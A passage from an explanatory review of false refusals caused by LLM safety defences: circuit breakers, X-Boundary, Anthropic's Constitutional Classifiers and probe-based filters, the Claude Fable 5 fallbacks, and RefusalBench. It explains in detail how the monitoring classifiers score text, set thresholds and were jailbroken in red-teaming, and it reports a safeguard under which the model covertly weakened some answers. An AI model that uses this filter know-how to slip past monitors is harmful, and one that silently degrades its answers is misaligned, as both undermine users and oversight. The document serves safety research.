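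| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 8.4% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

Single-turn circuit breaking, the version closest to the original method, nearly doubled refusals on all four sets. The increase on OR-Bench, from 8% to 14.3%, is much smaller than the one Thompson found. Lu, Liu and colleagues trained their own model, while Thompson tested the released one, and they may also have used different samples of prompts. Both results suggest that circuit breaking increases refusals, but it is less certain by how much.

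The multi-turn data improved robustness and roughly doubled refusals again, while MMLU fell only from 68.3% to 67.7%. The same normal-distribution calculation suggests that moving the threshold far enough to produce this fall in ASR would have raised refusals to about 41% on OR-Bench and 54% on PHTest, slightly above the measured 36% and 52%. On XSTest the calculation gives 38%, well above the measured 23.6%, perhaps because XSTest was in the retain set. Lu, Liu and colleagues write that they kept the original method's other data settings. If XSTest was in the retain set, refusals on it more than tripled even though the training was supposed to protect those prompts.

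Lu, Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the model's representations, where some borderline prompts lay among the harmful ones. X-Boundary addresses this in two ways. It adds borderline prompts with helpful answers to the retain set, 500 of them in the case of Llama 3, and it adds a third loss:

separation loss = max(0, cos(refusal, borderline))

The first representation comes from the model in training as it processes a refusal of a harmful request. The second comes from the original model as it processes a helpful answer to a borderline prompt. The loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles. Lu, Liu and colleagues use refusals because the other two losses together move most harmful representations towards those of refusals. Keeping refusals away from borderline answers therefore also keeps harmful text away from those answers.

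X-Boundary matched the attack success rate of multi-turn circuit breaking with far fewer refusals, which moving a threshold could not have achieved. Most of the improvement on OR-Bench came from the added borderline prompts rather than the new separation loss. The prompts were drawn from OR-Bench's own collection of 80,000, so the test favours a model trained on them, even though the researchers removed overlaps with the test questions. XSTest and OKTest, whose questions people wrote or checked by hand, are better evidence for the separation loss, which reduced refusals from 14% to 8.4% on XSTest and from 18% to 14% on OKTest. Adding more borderline prompts cannot replace the loss, because the attack success rate tended to rise as more were added.

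Llama 3 with X-Boundary still refused 28.7% of PHTest prompts, about twice as many as the original model. Mistral 7B's refusal rate also roughly doubled, from 13% to 26.3% on PHTest and from 10% to 19.2% on XSTest. Refusals rose by fewer percentage points on Qwen2.5-14B, from 4% to 5.2% on XSTest and from 4% to 8.3% on PHTest, while ActorAttack's success rate fell from 71.5% to 25%.

### Comparison with refusal training

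Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, reached a seemingly opposite result. They compared circuit breakers with ordinary refusal training and with a variant that also teaches the model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. They tested on 200 harmless prompts, half from XSTest and half from OR-Bench.

| Model | Refusal training | Refusal training with harmful openings | Circuit breakers |
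|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.0% | 36.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 20.0% | 28.5% | 16.5% |

Circuit breakers led to the fewest refusals of the three on every model. The comparison has no figures for the models before any of this training, so it shows that refusal training led to more over-refusal than circuit breakers did, but not whether circuit breakers increased it.

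The X-Boundary experiments included both comparisons, and their results largely match those of Xie and colleagues. Refusal training on multi-turn attacks made Llama 3 refuse 27.2% of XSTest, 42.3% of OKTest and 57.3% of PHTest, in each case more than circuit breaking did. On OR-Bench, however, refusal training led to fewer refusals than circuit breaking, 22% compared with 36%. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. A developer choosing between the two methods might therefore prefer circuit breakers, but should expect either one to produce more false refusals than an undefended model.

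Xie and colleagues attribute the lower rates to circuit breakers partly suppressing harmful answers instead of refusing them, which strengthens the habit of refusal less. Incoherent answers probably don't explain the lower rates, because the judge model was instructed to count them as refusals. However, circuit breakers may have had an advantage on XSTest, because the original recipe includes XSTest in its retain set, although Xie and colleagues kept their own training prompts separate from the test prompts. The sample is also small. On Llama 3 and Gemma, the gap between circuit breakers and the better form of refusal training was 3.5 percentage points, or seven prompts out of 200.

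## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the filters on Claude Fable 5

R2D2 and circuit breakers change the model itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also trained separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method as a defence against universal jailbreaks that could help a non-expert make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A non-expert would need correct, detailed answers at many steps, so a jailbreak that works on most questions is more dangerous than a single leaked answer.

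### How the classifiers learn what to block

The "constitution" is a list of the kinds of content the classifiers should block and the kinds they should allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes producing the most tightly controlled agents, and the permitted list includes common medicines and school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. The researchers then vary these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by adding known jailbreak techniques. For some versions, they also have a model generate new attacks. Finally, they add pools of harmless text.

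The input classifier scores the user's text. The output classifier updates its score after every token of the answer and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Its training examples have only one label for the whole text, so the loss adds up the error at every position:

loss = λ × next-token loss + Σ error(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text, and *p*ₜ is the estimated probability of harm after *t* tokens. The next-token loss is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and λ sets its weight. Over training, *p*ₜ gradually changes from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far. This matches real use, where one high score ends a harmless answer even if every later score would have been low.

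Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic also trains the classifiers to block attempts to set up a code with the model, whatever the coded message contains, so they may block a harmless puzzle written in a homemade cipher.

### Three systems with different refusal rates

Sharma and colleagues tested three systems, including a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to release.

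An improved version refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. On a sample of prompts from the prototype's attackers, its attack success rate was lower than the prototype's 0.5%. However, the attackers had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and nobody had yet attacked the improved version directly.

The third system covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals, so chance alone could move the figure by nearly 0.2 points either way. In an automated test with jailbreak techniques withheld from the training data, the attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%.

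### What lowered the cost

Sharma and colleagues credit the lower refusal rates to a much longer list of harmless categories, recalibrated thresholds, and more, and more varied, training data. For the chemical-weapons system, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. The system could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and could refuse at most 5% of single-turn WildChat requests.

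If the share of harmless text blocked by mistake is held fixed, a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless text can use a lower blocking threshold and catch more attacks. This explains why examples from the harmless list improved robustness by over 40%, even though the classifiers without them were still trained on the general pool of harmless text. The list includes ordinary chemistry, unrelated topics and harmful requests from other fields, such as counterfeiting money. The harmful requests train the classifier to block text about chemical weapons rather than anything alarming. Leaving out any of the three groups made the classifiers worse.

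Early experiments also suggested that developers could reduce false refusals by finding topics that a classifier wrongly blocks, adding them to the harmless list and retraining. X-Boundary similarly adds borderline prompts to its retain set. The researchers also found it better to build the classifiers from a model without safety training, probably because safety training gives a model its own, broader definition of harm. Such a model might, for example, treat every discussion of explosives as harmful.

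False positive rates remained high for chemistry. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of MMLU's chemistry questions but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be that small classifiers aren't good enough at advanced chemistry.

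### Why most blocked conversations can be harmless

Attacks are rare, so even a filter with a low false-refusal rate may block mostly harmless conversations. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that detects 95% of attacks and refuses 0.38% of harmless conversations will block 95 attacks and about 3,800 harmless conversations:

P(attack | blocked) = 95 / (95 + 3,800) ≈ 2.4%

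The filter blocks about 40 harmless conversations for every attack it stops. Catching the five attacks it misses would hardly change that ratio, but lowering the false-refusal rate to 0.05% would reduce the harmless conversations it blocks to about 500. Attacks would then make up 16% of everything blocked.

The overall rate would barely reflect how often the filter blocks chemists. If 1,000 of the million conversations were graduate-level chemistry questions and the filter blocked 26% of them, those 260 blocks would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate.

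The detection rate can also be misleading because it applies to single attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting past a filter at least once, even if it stops 95% of attempts. Human red-teaming, in which testers try to break the system, gives a better idea of what a persistent attacker can do.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign meant to use less compute and be harder to attack. It replaces the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores an answer together with the question. This helps catch harmful answers that look harmless on their own.

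The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so Anthropic added a first stage that uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. The first stage can therefore be oversensitive without causing refusals on its own. In one version, it passed on about 10% of traffic, but the whole system refused only 0.036% of traffic.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, similar to the probes that Zou and colleagues compared with circuit breakers. It calculates a harm score from activations the guarded model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. During training, the score is averaged over 16 tokens, which keeps one odd word from triggering a false alarm. The loss also gives the most weight to the positions where the harm score is highest. It therefore penalizes high scores on harmless text heavily, but penalizes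 the probe only slightly for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

On its own, the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did. In the final system, it passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so in tests on recorded jailbreaks a combination caught more attacks than either alone.

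The table compares the designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 0.01871 (13 in 695,000) | 100 |
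| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 0.00885 (2 in 226,000) | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 0.036% | 0.00878 (5 in 569,000) | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 0.00505 (1 in 198,000) | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail. But its vulnerability rate is based on a single discovery. At the older design's rate, testers would be expected to make about 3.7 discoveries in 198,000 queries, and they would make one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence for scoring questions and answers together is stronger, since the three designs that do so had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Experts working outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed substantial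 effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the new design may explain little of that difference. Their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The 2025 rate is also a percentage of conversations rather than of queries, as in the 2026 paper. If each conversation contained five queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.25% of conversations would include a refusal.

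Even the rates within the table aren't strictly comparable, because the systems guarded different Claude models and handled traffic from different periods. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the forbidden questions between rounds of red-teaming.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic said that the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity called for broader filters, and that it would rather release the model with overly strict filters than wait. When a classifier flagged a request in these areas, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told the user it had done so.

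Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch, called a fallback. This figure is not a false-refusal rate, because some of the flagged requests were risky and the older model could still answer many of the others. The average is a poor guide to how often biologists encounter fallbacks, since most biology and chemistry requests triggered one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the extra strictness as a "safety margin". The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter reaches only low-risk material. Suppose a disguise can lower a request's harm score by up to *d*. To catch a disguised request whose true score is *h*, the threshold must be below *h* − *d*. The filter then also blocks every harmless request that scores between *h* − *d* and *h*. Stronger disguises require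 a wider margin and cause more false refusals.

The loudest early complaints were about another safeguard, under which Fable 5 would, without telling the user, weaken its answers to some requests about building advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers and developers objected within hours to the paragraph describing it in the model's 319-page system card, its safety documentation. The weakening would also have been hard to measure, because a weakened answer doesn't look like a refusal.

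Two days after the release, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback. In statements quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and users would now see every switch to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic considered the original gap minor, since its own tests had found that weaker models could do the same things.

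In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing after the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from risky ones, but the company also moved the boundary to allow more requests. The post does not report the attack success rate before and after the change, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from the moved boundary.

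By September, some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

False refusals could still cost users money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for some requests it blocks before the model answers, including those stopped by the biology filter. Anthropic limits these charges to the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which do not include cybersecurity. The classifiers also check files and search results, so they may block a request because of text the user did not write.

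Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that it still has strong cybersecurity and biology filters. Organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model for verified users.

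Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker might send the same request. Even a better classifier can't distinguish them from the text alone, but verifying who users are can help.

### Separating the filter from the model

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 models handle requests for help with protein research. It used 47 sets of three prompts that pose similar tasks but involve proteins of increasing biological risk. The lowest tier uses ordinary human proteins, the middle tier uses proteins from dangerous pathogens such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the highest covers toxins and the most tightly regulated organisms. The paper calls the middle tier "borderline", and its prompts are not necessarily harmless.

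Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. These figures cover all three tiers, so they are not false-refusal rates. To measure how well each model distinguished between tiers, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model scores zero if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts, so the additional requests it refused were apparently harmless.

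The odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for models reached through Anthropic's own service than for the others. Weidener and colleagues attribute this to the service rather than to the models' training. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals had the same coded reason, and changing the system prompt moved its models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models tested. Both findings are consistent with a separate filter, but a model could also learn to refuse uniformly. The benchmark tests the model and its filters together, so it cannot show which of them produced the refusals.

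Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports very low over-refusal by the Fable 5 model itself in tests related to the company's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. RefusalBench predates Fable 5, whose release allows a cleaner test of whether refusals come from a model's training or its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a researcher with access to both could send them the same harmless biology prompts. Any consistent difference in refusals or fallbacks would come from the safeguards.
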